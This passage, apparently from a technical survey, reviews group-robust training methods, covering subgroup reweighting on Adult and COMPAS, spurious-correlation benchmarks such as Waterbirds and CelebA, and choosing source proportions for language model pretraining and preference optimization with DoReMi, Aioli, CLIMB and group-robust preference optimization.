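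The gains can be much smaller when subgroups do not depend on the label. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) divided Adult by sex, with women making up 10% of the training data and half of the test data. Sampling kept the distribution within each sex the same, so only the proportions changed. Pooled training gave a test accuracy of 82.8%, and weights between the training and target proportions, chosen by cross-validation, gave 83.1%. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, the same method with race as the subgroup raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%. If nearly the same rule is best for both subgroups, changing their weights has little effect on the model.

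The best proportions need not be exactly equal either. Pan and colleagues studied a linear classifier with one feature that reflects the label and another that reflects an attribute, and tested it on four equally common subgroups. With balanced training data, its accuracy was 92.1%. A tenth of the proportions they tried gave at least 91.8%. In this model, equal proportions are optimal because they match the test data, and small departures from an optimum reduce accuracy only slightly. The calculation assumes enough data to find the best classifier for each mixture, so it leaves out the sampling error of a small subgroup. Pan and colleagues also derived the direction in which changing the proportions raises accuracy fastest, and used it to set targets for resampling and last-layer retraining.

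All of these methods become less reliable when the rare subgroup is also rare in the validation data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods on small image datasets with this problem and found that they had too few minority examples to choose settings or models reliably. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent of these, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds altered images to the training data to break misleading correlations. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to already trained networks, which probably put it at a disadvantage, since such networks may have little training loss left to reweight.

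Group DRO also has trouble when the test data contain something new. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), Group DRO did well when each class had one misleading background in training. On a harder test with several backgrounds per class, including unseen ones, the only methods to exceed 60% accuracy on the worst group and 80% on average were two versions of eX2L, which uses visual explanations to regularise training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the rarest Waterbirds subgroup, and most earlier methods lost accuracy. On CelebA, changing the images within the rare subgroup reduced one leading method's worst-subgroup accuracy by about 35%.

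Better stopping rules can't always make pooled training robust. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines shifts in which the relation between an example's source and its label changes. During pooled training, worst-group accuracy under the shift never approached its value without the shift, so even choosing the stopping point using the shifted test data would not have yielded a robust model.

### Choosing source proportions for language models

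Developers of language models have to choose the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources in the training data. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues chose them with group DRO. They trained a small reference model on the default proportions, then a second small model to minimise its worst excess loss over the reference, which is a form of regret. They averaged the adversary's weights over training and used them as the proportions for an eight-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default proportions, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

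The large model itself minimised ordinary pooled loss on the new mixture. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times, so they don't fit it perfectly and the proportions still matter.

*Aioli* (2024) found that no existing method it tested consistently beat sampling equally from every source on average test perplexity. *CLIMB* (2025) moved further from the worst-case approach by aiming for high performance on chosen benchmarks, so a source can lose most of its weight if it doesn't help with them. It clusters web text by meaning, trains small models on different mixtures of the clusters, and uses their scores to predict a better mixture.

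Some work on post-training, which adapts a finished language model to people's preferences, still uses the worst-case objective. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) treat people with different preferences as subgroups and give more weight to the subgroups with higher loss. This improved results for the worst-served groups. Different groups can want different answers to the same prompt, so more data alone would not remove the conflict.
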